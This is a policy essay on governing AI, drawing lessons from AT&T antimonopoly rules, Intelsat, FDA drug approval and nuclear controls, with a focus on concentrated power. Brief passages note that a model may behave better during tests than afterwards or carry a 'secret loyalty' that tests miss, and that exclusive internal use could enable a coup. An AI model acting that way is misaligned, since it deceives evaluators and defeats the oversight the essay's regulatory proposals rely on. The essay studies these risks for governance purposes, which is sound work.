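In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose using these tools on AI. They want rules that apply before a company abuses its position, because antitrust cases come afterwards and can take years. The AT&T case took almost a decade from complaint to breakup. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications.

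While chips are scarce, designers and manufacturers would have to treat their customers equally. Governments could also direct subsidies to newcomers. The 2022 CHIPS Act provided $52.7 billion for the American semiconductor industry, and such money can create competitors or make the largest companies harder to challenge.

Their most drastic proposal is to separate cloud computing from the layers above it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could not rent out computing capacity while selling their own AI models and applications. A 1906 law similarly barred railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, because a railroad with its own coal mine had a reason to delay everyone else's coal.

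A weaker rule would let a cloud company sell models as long as it treated competing developers equally. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation because it is easier to enforce. An inspector can see whether a cloud company sells models, but would have to study prices, contracts and waiting times to know whether it favours its own. AT&T's long resistance to equal-access rules supports their view. Separation alone wouldn't be enough, because an independent cloud company could still turn customers away or overcharge some of them. They would also require cloud companies to accept all customers, with few exceptions, at published prices.

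Similar access rules would stop AI developers from reserving their models for their own applications. A common interface would let a business replace an OpenAI model with a Google one without rewriting its software. Regulators might also require competitors to use federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model while each keeps its own data. The company with the most users would then have less of an advantage, because all the participants would benefit from the shared model.

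Public and cooperative services could compete with private ones. Universities, charities and the government might jointly own a cloud for research, or people might earn a stake in a model by contributing data. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that a public programme could backfire if it just bought capacity from the dominant cloud companies.

They doubted that open models could replace these rules, because the owners of chips and clouds could favour their own products. Sitaraman returned to the subject in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, matched or beat American models with a fraction of the resources. The 2024 article's prediction that open models might quickly fall behind now looks wrong, but its concern about chips and clouds holds up better, because open models do little to loosen control of them.

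### Where AI differs from a telephone network

In 1974 a company that wanted to sell long-distance calls to a house in Ohio needed the wire into that house. Few things in AI are as hard to avoid. If Google refuses to rent chips to a developer, the developer can try Microsoft or CoreWeave, although a shortage could make the delay costly. The closest thing to AT&T's local network may be TSMC's factories, which even Nvidia's rivals depend on. Structural separation wouldn't help there, because TSMC doesn't sell AI models. A duty to treat customers equally might help, but the company's main regulator is in Taiwan.

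Separation also wouldn't stop a developer that rents its hardware, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, from becoming powerful on its own. The rule fits Google much better, since Google competes with developers that rent its chips.

Interconnection has no exact equivalent in AI. Once AT&T had to carry MCI's calls, MCI's customers could reach any telephone in the country, so a small company could offer much the same service as a large one. Connecting a weak model to a strong one would not make the weak one more capable. A common interface is more like the right to keep a telephone number, because it makes switching providers easier but doesn't create a better alternative. The comparison would be closer if AI agents started to deal mainly with each other. If a dominant company's agents then refused to deal with any other company's, it would be acting much as AT&T did towards MCI, and a duty to connect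 would be an obvious remedy.

A government could imitate the 1956 decree by making a dominant developer license its model weights. AT&T's history suggests that this would help most in markets the developer didn't control. If the developer also owned the phone software or office programs through which people used AI, competitors might get the model free but, like the telephone makers, have few customers. Weights are also riskier to share than patents, because anyone who copies them has a finished product rather than a description of something to build, and the copies can't be recalled.

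Telephone service changed slowly, which gave regulators time to define it. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that AI is stable enough to regulate because its layers and leading companies persist even as the products change. The evidence since 2024 is mixed. TSMC has become more dominant, but Nvidia has lost ground and newcomers have joined the largest cloud providers. The boundaries between layers may not last either. A cloud company that charges for answers from a model running on its own chips could be described as selling either computing or AI. The FCC had the same difficulty separating telephone service from computing, and had to revise its rules twice in 15 years.

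AT&T's wires were in the United States, where the FCC and the states could regulate them. American law can reach most of the leading AI developers, but much less of their supply chain.

Common carriage would also complicate the limits developers place on how their models are used. A developer could probably still prohibit mass surveillance if the ban applied to every customer, but it would have more difficulty refusing a particular customer only because it distrusted them. A carriage rule for AI would therefore need to specify which refusals are allowed and who settles disputes between developers and customers.

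### Britain's telegraph cables

AT&T had to obey its government, but when a government itself benefits from a network, foreigners have no regulator to complain to. By 1900 private companies based in London ran most of the world's undersea telegraph cables. Tworek (2016), in *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network*, stresses that many of these companies were multinational and that British officials didn't control their cables. But the officials did control landing rights, the permission to bring a cable ashore. In the late 1890s, after ten years of negotiations, they refused landing rights to a German-American cable, and its owners had to route it through the Azores.

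Officials had also been planning for a crisis. History Ireland's *Ireland, Telecommunications and International Politics 1866-1922* describes an 1885 recommendation to land cables only on imperial soil or in friendly countries, duplicate them in case of damage and censor messages in an emergency.

Britain used this advantage the day after it entered the First World War. The BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One* describes how a British ship cut almost all of Germany's communications with the outside world on 5 August 1914. Much of the world's traffic then had to use British lines, where censors handled 80 million messages during the war. One intercepted message revealed that Germany had offered American territory to Mexico, and helped bring the United States into the war. Germany could hardly do the same to Britain, because it would have had to cut 49 cables, according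 to the Museum of the History of Science, and the British owned most of the equipment for cutting and repairing them.

No rule prevented any of this. The member states of the International Telegraph Union had agreed on technical standards but not on what could happen to communications in wartime. Britain's power declined mainly because others built alternatives. Fear of British control had already led Germany to invest in radio, and the German company Telefunken earned 70–80% of its revenue from government contracts in its early years. The war also pushed the United States to invest in radio and its own cables, as War on the Rocks' *Trans-Atlantic Bandwidth* recounts. By the 1930s competition from shortwave radio had helped bring the cable companies close to bankruptcy.

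aashishreddy, a commentator on Substack, compares this with the position of countries that depend on American or Chinese AI. In both cases, building a network costs so much that most countries use somebody else's, and the owner's government can withhold access or attach conditions. The suggested remedies are to buy from several suppliers, make it easy to switch and keep some computing capacity at home or with allies.

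The comparison works best for a country that only rents access to AI models, because the supplier could cut it off within a day. A country with its own chips and copies of open-weight models could keep using them, although it would gradually fall behind. Export controls also encourage substitutes, as the British cables did, and Huawei has been catching up with Nvidia in China. But Britain's advantage lasted for decades, and AI might change the balance of power much sooner.

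### Intelsat's shared satellites

In the 1960s the United States could probably have built a global satellite network alone, but chose to share one. AT&T had told the FCC in 1960 that it wanted to build its own. American officials disliked the idea of another AT&T monopoly, and expected the company to neglect poor countries because most international calls were between the United States and Europe. They also wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space.

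Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, describes how ownership of communications satellites was shared. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, and split its shares equally between telecommunications companies and the public. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own the satellites jointly, with COMSAT as manager.

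Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system. The United States began with about 60% and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for certain decisions, including budgets and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them.

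The founders had also agreed to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the United States at 40% of the votes and ended COMSAT's role as manager. Intelsat had reached every inhabited continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade.

AT&T lost the chance to own the network, while America's allies gained access to the technology and a real say in how Intelsat ran the network. Developing countries got satellite service but had no part in the founding negotiations, partly because the United States expected them to demand one vote per country.

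### Would an Intelsat for AI share power?

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and its members would ban frontier training anywhere else. The nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

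The United States would have 52% of the shares and votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves, and the rest would be for sale. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders.

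The second condition matters because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought all of the 23% for sale, and only the countries' shares counted towards the two-thirds, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or about 68%. It could then reach two-thirds alone, but would still need five other founders to agree.

An American government might also ignore the votes and seize the project. Forethought's design therefore puts half the data centres outside the United States and gives every founding government a switch that could shut down the project's data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

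Intelsat shows that a leading country will sometimes share control because it benefits from doing so. Its founders signed their first agreement only two years after Congress created COMSAT. The United States depends on its allies even more for AI than it did for satellites, since making the most advanced chips requires Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, which gives the allies bargaining power. A joint AI project would also constrain an American president more than a national project would, and a developer without close competitors could slow down when its work became dangerous.

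However, the comparison between Intelsat and AGI is weakest on military use, where the stakes are highest. Armed forces built their own satellites and left Intelsat to serve mostly civilian customers, but keeping AGI out of military use would be harder. Governments also funded much of the early satellite technology, whereas private companies lead AI development and own most of the chips. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a project with many member countries could hardly prevent the technology from spreading.

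The United States also later accepted a smaller share of the vote because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. If AI helped it build better AI, its lead might grow instead, and the other founders would have less bargaining power when they renegotiated. Kill switches could help only if they still worked at that point.

Forethought tentatively favours such a project over the alternatives it considers feasible, but one of its main doubts is that the project would concentrate power. Most of the world would have little say in it. Even Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join. Intelsat's monopoly ended after countries launched domestic and regional satellites and companies laid fibre-optic cables, but the AGI project's members would promise not to build a competitor.

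## What did drug approval do to the power of drug companies?

Telephone regulators decided whom AT&T had to serve and which businesses it could enter. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a blunter power over drug companies, which is to forbid the sale of a new drug altogether. Under pre-market approval, a company may not sell a drug until the FDA has judged the evidence for it.

People who want an "FDA for AI" usually want safer models, but the FDA's history also matters to anyone worried about concentrated power, because the most important American drug law began as an attack on monopoly.

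### How a drug reaches the market

The British Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, divides the process into five steps:

1. The company finds a promising molecule in the laboratory and plans how to develop it.
2. It tests the drug on animals. The FDA reviews the results and decides whether tests on people can begin.
3. Once the FDA and an ethics board have accepted its plan, it tests the drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 usually involves fewer than 100 people for several months and looks for a safe dose. Phase 2 gives the drug to as many as several hundred patients for up to two years, to see whether it works and what side effects it has. Phase 3 involves up to 3,000 people and lasts one to four years.
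4. The FDA reviews the results. It may inspect the company's records or consult outside advisers before it approves the drug, rejects it or asks for more evidence.
5. Once the drug is on sale, the FDA collects reports of harm. It can demand new warnings or take the drug off the market.

Before a trial starts, the company and the FDA agree on its endpoint, the outcome that will count as success, such as survival or the size of a tumour. The company can't then search the results for something that happened to improve.

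Even a large trial can miss a rare danger. Suppose a drug kills one user in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in a trial, the chance of seeing at least one such death is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

Monitoring drugs after they go on sale is essential, but companies have less reason to cooperate once they have their approval. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

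### From false labels to proof of safety

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned the interstate sale of mislabelled and adulterated drugs, and a 1912 amendment banned false claims about what drugs could cure. Officials could act only against products already on sale.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, so that it could sell the drug as a liquid. The mixture killed 105 people, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*. No law had required the company to test it. Officials could seize the remaining bottles only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that the mixture contained alcohol.

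Bills to strengthen the law had been failing in Congress for years, but one passed in 1938. A company now had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. It didn't have to show that the drug worked. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

### Senator Kefauver's inquiry into prices

In late 1959 Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on why prescription drugs cost so much. Cebrián Villar and López García (2017), in *Assessing the Impact of Field-of-Use Restrictions in Patent Licensing Agreements*, used the hearing records to reconstruct how large drug companies avoided competing on price.

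A company with a drug patent usually licensed it only to other large companies, and the licence often forbade them to sell the drug in bulk. A small company therefore couldn't buy the raw ingredient and make cheap tablets from it. It could buy only finished tablets, at about the price a pharmacy paid. The hearings also revealed that several makers of similar antibiotics had charged the same price, $5.10 for sixteen tablets, for almost a decade.

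Patents were only part of the problem. Doctors chose the brand and often didn't know its price, and 44 states passed laws in the 1950s that stopped pharmacists from substituting a cheaper one. Companies therefore competed for doctors' attention. In 1958 the 20 largest companies spent 24% of their sales on selling and 6.4% on research. The industry introduced more than 4,560 new prescription drugs between 1951 and 1961, but only 360 were new chemical entities, meaning drugs without a chemical precedent on the market. Most of the others were variations on existing drugs.

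Cebrián Villar and López García found that the restrictive licences mattered most when hospitals or government agencies were buying. These customers cared about price, so small companies could win their business if the licence let them obtain the drug in bulk. In pharmacies, prices stayed high even where small companies sold the same drug, because the small companies couldn't afford to advertise it to doctors. AT&T's free patents had a similar limitation, since a licence was of little use to a telephone maker without customers.

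Kefauver's bill targeted several of these sources of power. After three years, the owner of a drug patent would have had to license it to any qualified competitor for a royalty of at most 8%. A modified drug would have received a patent only if it worked significantly better than the original. The bill also encouraged doctors to prescribe drugs by their generic names and required companies to prove that new drugs worked.

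### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Kefauver lost control of the bill because he refused to give up its patent provisions. The historians Jeremy Greene and Scott Podolsky tell the story in an article reprinted on the website Pharmaceutical Intelligence. Opponents said proving one drug better than another would be "completely impracticable". In June 1962, officials from the Kennedy administration and the drug industry presented a substitute bill that left patents alone. Kefauver protested, but the administration's support faded and the bill seemed dead.

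That summer Americans learned about thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many other countries had prescribed to pregnant women. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimates that it caused deformities in 20,000 children worldwide and led to 80,000 miscarriages and infant deaths. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence of safety. Even so, the company had given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors. *Orphans in the Market* explains that the law let companies give experimental drugs to qualified investigators as long as they labeled them as such.

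Congress passed a heavily revised bill that October, without most of the original provisions meant to increase price competition. A company now needed the FDA's permission to begin human trials, and couldn't sell a drug until the FDA had actively approved it. The FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* describes the central change, a requirement for "substantial evidence" that a new drug worked.

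The law still took some power away from drug companies. The FDA and outside scientists re-examined about 3,400 drugs that had reached the market since 1938, and by 1984 they had found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Companies could no longer rely on advertising to keep an ineffective drug on sale indefinitely. But a company that held the patent on an effective drug could charge as much as before.

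### How a complaint about power became a safety rule

Thalidomide does not seem to have distracted Congress from monopoly. The bill had already lost its patent provisions when the scandal reached the American public, and the scandal then saved what remained.

The safety provisions had several political advantages over compulsory licensing. Licensing would have cost a few companies a great deal and saved each patient a modest amount, so the companies had more reason to fight it than patients had to organise for it. Thalidomide's victims were easier to picture than an inflated price. Large companies could also accept a law that required trials but left their patents intact. And the FDA already reviewed drugs, whereas no agency had run an industry-wide licensing system. A single law isn't enough evidence to tell how much each of these advantages mattered.

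Disasters have shaped drug laws elsewhere too. *New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024) traces Britain's Medicines Act of 1968 to thalidomide. An AI disaster might similarly lead to a law against that kind of disaster without limiting the companies' power, even if that power had helped to cause it. Anyone who wanted the law to limit that power as well would need a provision ready beforehand, and allies to defend it when officials and companies negotiated a compromise.

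Drug prices remained a political problem. Sixty years after Kefauver's hearings, senators were again questioning drug company executives about prices, as WFDD's *Senate Inquiry On Drug Prices Echoes Landmark Hearings Held 60 Years Ago* reported. In 2022, Congress gave Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, the power to negotiate some drug prices for the first time.

### Fewer new drugs and weaker small companies

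The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies introduced about 40 new chemical entities a year before 1962 and about 16 a year afterwards. Using data from 1948 to 1962, Peltzman predicted that there would have been no such fall without the law, so he blamed the law for all of it. He estimated that the law hurt patients as much as a 5–10% tax on drugs would have, even after counting the money they no longer wasted on ineffective ones.

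There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. Introductions of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law. A count of new drugs also gives a slightly altered tranquilliser the same weight as a cure for a fatal disease. The law's benefits are hard to measure too, since nobody knows how many dangerous drugs it kept off the market.

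A comparison with Britain helps separate the law's effect from other causes. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, calculated how many new drugs companies produced for each dollar of research. Over the 1960s that number fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser. If a decline like Britain's would have happened anyway, American regulation accounts for the remaining factor of two. That effect is large but much smaller than Peltzman's estimate. It may be an underestimate, because Britain also tightened its rules after thalidomide.

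Lacy Glenn Thomas's *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) bears most directly on power because it examined the effects of drug approval on large and small companies separately. Small American companies suffered a devastating fall in research productivity. Large companies' productivity fell only moderately, and the sales they gained as their small competitors weakened more than made up for the loss.

This is probably because a trial costs about the same whoever pays for it. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that a multi-stage trial can cost tens of millions of dollars. A $50 million trial would take 1% of the annual revenue of a company with $5 billion in sales, but 50% of the revenue of a company with $100 million. Because power is relative, a costly rule can burden every company and still make the largest ones more powerful, even if officials are neither corrupt nor friendly to large companies.

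Small companies continued to do drug research, but many came to depend on large ones. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the company that takes a drug through the FDA often isn't the one that discovered it. Experience with approval had become a valuable asset, so a small company with a promising molecule might have to sell it to a company that had that experience.

### Cheap copies needed their own law

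The 1962 law also protected companies whose patents had expired. A competitor copying a newer drug generally had to repeat expensive trials, even though the FDA already knew that the drug worked. Few competitors found this worthwhile, partly because other companies could then have sold the same copy. In 1983 only about 35% of top-selling drugs with expired patents had a generic version, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *How Increased Competition from Generic Drugs Has Affected Prices and Returns in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1998).

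The Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984 gave generic drugs a shorter route to approval. A generic's maker had to show that the copy contained the same active ingredient and delivered it to the body in the same way, but could rely on the original company's trials for the rest. In return, companies that developed new drugs could get up to five extra years of patent protection to make up for time lost to trials and review. The Congressional Budget Office found that generics' share of prescriptions rose from 19% in 1984 to 43% in 1996. States helped by repealing laws that stopped pharmacists from substituting cheaper versions.

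Approval itself probably helped too. In the 1950s doctors had preferred famous brands partly because they couldn't judge the quality of a small company's tablets. Once the FDA certified that a copy was equivalent, its maker no longer needed a famous name. The FDA had made it expensive to enter the market, and Congress had to tell it to make entry cheaper.

Owners of patented drugs still tried to delay competition, and some paid generic companies to stay out of the market. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that such payments could break competition law.

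### The regulator's own power

The FDA gained power from the 1962 law too. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has spent much of his career studying how the agency acquired and used that power. In his article with Ezell, he defines approval regulation as a combination of compulsory tests and a veto. The tests provide most of the evidence on which the regulator can base a veto, and the veto prevents a company from running the tests and then ignoring a bad result.

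The veto influences companies even when the FDA doesn't use it. A drug company earns more from its newest drugs than from its old ones, so even a very profitable company depends on the FDA's next decision. Companies therefore have good reason to run more tests than they otherwise would, use the methods that officials prefer and stay on good terms with those officials. European regulators, who used to be more lenient, moved towards the American approach.

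Drug companies also influence the FDA. Fees from the companies it regulates pay for about half of its budget of around $8 billion. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that about 25% of FDA advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period. The consultancy McKinsey advised the agency on opioid policy while opioid companies were paying the firm to help them sell more.

Britain divides the power between two bodies. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency decides whether a company may sell a drug, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises whether the public health service should pay for it. The institute can recommend against a safe and effective drug because an older one works as well and costs less. It makes the kind of comparison that Kefauver's opponents called impracticable, and gives the health service some bargaining power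 over companies whose drugs are already approved.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts and recommended requiring regulatory approval for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Developers would tell a regulator about large training runs, submit to independent audits and prove that a model was safe enough before releasing it. Other regulators, such as those for medicine, would separately approve risky uses. The institute warns that compliance costs could favour large companies, and suggests lighter requirements for small ones with fewer users. But its report deliberately leaves out the FDA's political economy, which includes most of the evidence on who gained power from drug approval.

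Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a similar proposal in a podcast interview in October 2026. He said that companies do "about $1 billion worth of work" to convince the FDA that a drug is safe, and that this "seems like the very least we should have for AI" (Entrepreneur, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). The idea had come up at a private briefing for senators, and he thought governments might have only a year or two to prepare (Huxiu, *Hinton最新访谈*, 2026). His main concern is that people will lose control of AI, so he is asking for a safety rule from the start, though he doesn't want to stop AI development.

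Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* includes the "unprecedented concentration of power by a few private companies" among the risks that justify an approval agency for AI. Approval is a poor remedy for that risk, because a safe model can still make its owner dominant, and an agency that judged only whether models were dangerous would have no grounds to reject it.

The proposals also go further than any current bill that would require tests before release without letting a regulator act on the results. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* opposes giving anyone a veto over release. It argues that AI models produce speech, so making developers wait for permission may violate the First Amendment. It also argues that nobody has explained what it would mean to prove a model safe. It favors voluntary tests and early access for people who defend computer systems.

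### Can a regulator test a general model like a drug?

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use and weighs its risks against its benefits for that use. A side effect that would be unacceptable in a headache pill may be tolerable in a cancer drug. No single judgement of this kind can cover an AI model that can both write poems and find flaws in banking software.

Approval suits AI built for a particular purpose much better. By May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). The AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* concludes that approval translates best to applications, where a regulator can test whether a product is safe and works. But a regulator that approved only applications would miss the companies that develop the underlying models, where power is more concentrated. A start-up that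 sold software to hospitals would pay the full cost of trials, while the developer whose model it rented might pay nothing.

A general model also lacks an agreed endpoint. Regulators know that drugs often damage the liver, how to measure the damage and how many patients they need to detect it. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of comparable measures for AI catastrophes one of the main obstacles to approval. Testers can try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour only in ways they have thought of. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis failed in this way because they didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than afterwards.

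Running more tests on an AI model wouldn't necessarily give the same confidence as adding more patients to a drug trial. Patients in a drug trial differ from one another, so 3,000 of them provide a lot of evidence about how the next patient will react. A million copies of a model share the same weights, and one instruction that nobody tried in testing might make all of them fail in the same way.

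Finally, a drug remains the same molecule for as long as the company sells it, but a developer may update a model every few weeks, and its customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools. The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical software by letting a company submit a plan for future changes with its application. The company then needs new approval only if it goes beyond the plan or adds a new use. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* also calls for repeated checks on how health AI performs in the places that use it. Neither measure would help much with open weights, because a developer can't recall every copy or know how people have changed them.

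Regulators might overcome some of these problems with practice. Davies and Smakman argue that governments often need regulation to gather the evidence for better regulation. The FDA's methods developed alongside the science of clinical trials over most of a century. If Hinton is right about the time available, an AI regulator would have to start with crude tests and a limited veto, and improve them while models were changing.

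### Who would gain power from AI approval?

A rule that applied only to sales would leave an AI developer free to use its best model internally. This gap matters less for drugs, because a company gains little from a medicine it can't sell, whereas an AI developer can extend its lead with an unreleased model. If the regulator delayed that model's release for a year, the developer's executives would have access to abilities that the public and their competitors lacked. Exclusive access is one of the conditions that could make an AI-enabled coup possible.

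An approval rule meant to limit power would therefore have to cover internal use as well as sales. The FDA is a precedent because it controls experiments on people long before a drug goes on sale. The equivalent for AI would be requiring companies to get permission before they train a very large model or use it internally. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of approval before training, because thieves could steal a model even if its developer never released it. But earlier approval would give the regulator much more power over AI research.

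The regulator might also find a concentrated industry convenient. Carpenter and Ezell suggest, but don't claim to have proved, that approval may work best when there are few enough companies for officials to know and watch them all. An agency that had to inspect hundreds of developers might welcome rules that reduced the number to five.

Whoever controlled an AI approval agency could pressure all the developers at once. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, the Pentagon could exclude the company from defence work, but Anthropic could still sell Claude to everyone else. A president who controlled the agency could threaten the company's entire business by delaying its next model, and might never have to state the real reason. Deadlines, published reasons and quick court appeals would make this harder.

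Smaller developers would need something like the 1984 law from the beginning, perhaps a shorter review for a model that is no more capable than one the regulator has already approved. But matching test scores don't establish that two models are alike in the way that two tablets with the same active ingredient are, since one model could have a secret loyalty that the tests don't detect. The FDA has had trouble even with simpler products. It lets many medical devices onto the market because they resemble earlier ones, and after several generations of small changes, some differ greatly from the device it originally reviewed. A shorter review for AI would therefore still need its own checks for hidden behaviour, which small developers could more easily afford if the regulator paid for them with fees from the largest companies.

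## Did nuclear controls limit power or concentrate it?

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress made the federal government the only lawful owner of bomb material and the plants that produced it. This went much further than drug regulation, under which a company needs the FDA's permission to sell a medicine but still owns it.

Nuclear controls left enormous power with the few governments that have the weapons and, in the United States, with the president alone. People who want strict control of AI often cite nuclear weapons as a technology that governments managed to restrain, since only nine countries have them and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

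### A civilian monopoly

The US army ran the Manhattan Project, and the first bill to govern the peacetime program would have given officers a large say in it. Many of the project's scientists lobbied against the bill, and a rival bill became law in August 1946. From January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a body of five civilians, ran the laboratories, the plants and the stock of bombs. The president chose the commissioners, the Senate confirmed them, and a joint committee of Congress oversaw their work.

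The army lost power to civilian officials, but everyone outside the government lost power too. No company could own fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all information about bombs and reactors became "restricted data", which was secret from the moment somebody thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government. The secrecy applied even to allies such as Britain, which lost access to the research although its scientists had helped to build the bomb. Britain developed its own weapon and tested it in 1952.

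Secrecy also gave officials power over their critics. In 1954 the AEC withdrew the security clearance of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Without clearance, he couldn't read the documents relevant to the debate. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its writer had pieced together without access to secret files. The order lasted about six months, until similar information appeared elsewhere and the government dropped the case.

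In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission then had to both promote the industry and regulate it. In the mid-1960s its experts found that the worst reactor accident could be more serious than an earlier study had suggested, and the commission withheld their findings from the public until 1973. Congress had also limited the industry's liability for an accident to $560 million, most of which the government would pay.

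Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The people who inspected reactors no longer had to promote nuclear power, but the federal government kept its monopoly on weapons. A similar rule for AI would be easy to write and check. Under it, no agency that funds or buys from AI developers could also decide whether their models are safe.

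### One person's authority to launch

Under the 1946 law, the president could order the AEC to hand weapons to the armed forces for whatever use he considered necessary for national defence, so civilian control ultimately rested with one person.

At first that control had a physical check, because an attack needed both the bombs, which the AEC kept, and the air force's aircraft. President Truman refused to give the military custody in 1948, but he began to transfer weapons in 1951, and by the late 1960s the armed forces held nearly all of them. From 1962 the government fitted some weapons with permissive action links, locks that open only with a code. These made it harder for a rogue officer to start a war, but they also moved power up to whoever could release the codes.

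Today the US president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* describes the aide who follows the president with the nuclear "football", and the "biscuit", a card the president uses to prove his or her identity. The president doesn't have to ask for advice, and the defense secretary has no veto. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know an order came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him.

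The usual defence of this arrangement is speed. Missiles fired from Russia could arrive in about half an hour, possibly before a committee had reached a decision. That is a good reason to let one person order retaliation, but a poor one for letting the same person start a nuclear war, when the United States could take longer to decide. Ted Lieu and Edward Markey, two Democrats in Congress, have repeatedly proposed a bill to forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The bill is clear about who is restricted, what they may not do and when an exception applies. Enforcement is weak, however, because Congress might learn of a breach only after the launch, so the rule would work only if officers refused to carry out the order.

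A War on the Rocks essay compares the president with the heads of AI companies, who can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. It points out that the president answers to voters and can be impeached, removed under the Twenty-fifth Amendment or disobeyed by the military, while the executives answer mainly to investors. One of those executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, has called for governments to be able to stop risky releases.

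Impeachment and the Twenty-fifth Amendment are far too slow to stop a launch, however, so the last real protection is a person who refuses the order. AI could replace some of those people. According to a Federation of American Scientists report on an expert meeting (FAS, 2026), there is a lot of room for policies to reduce the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control. One such policy would require a human officer at each stage where an officer can refuse today.

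The comparison also leaves out an AI executive's power to withhold a model and use it privately instead of releasing it. For anyone who fears a coup, private use is a greater worry than release, which gives the model's abilities to many people and causes harm later if some of them misuse it.

### The plan to take the bomb away from every country

In early 1946 a panel led by David Lilienthal, later the AEC's first chairman, considered how the world might control atomic energy. Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. The panel's report, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, concluded that inspection alone would fail because a country could use the same uranium mines and many of the same plants for electricity or for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess what its government intended.

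The panel proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous activity itself. Any country found mining uranium on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for, so inspectors would only have to find out who was mining, without judging motives they had no way to verify. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so that none could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory. Forethought's proposal for an international AI project applies the same idea by putting half the data centres outside the United States.

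Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented an altered version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only at the last stage, once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls afterwards.

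Either order would have left one side exposed. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its monopoly without knowing whether anyone else was building a bomb, and Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own work while the Americans still had bombs. At the end of December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan and none voted against it, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

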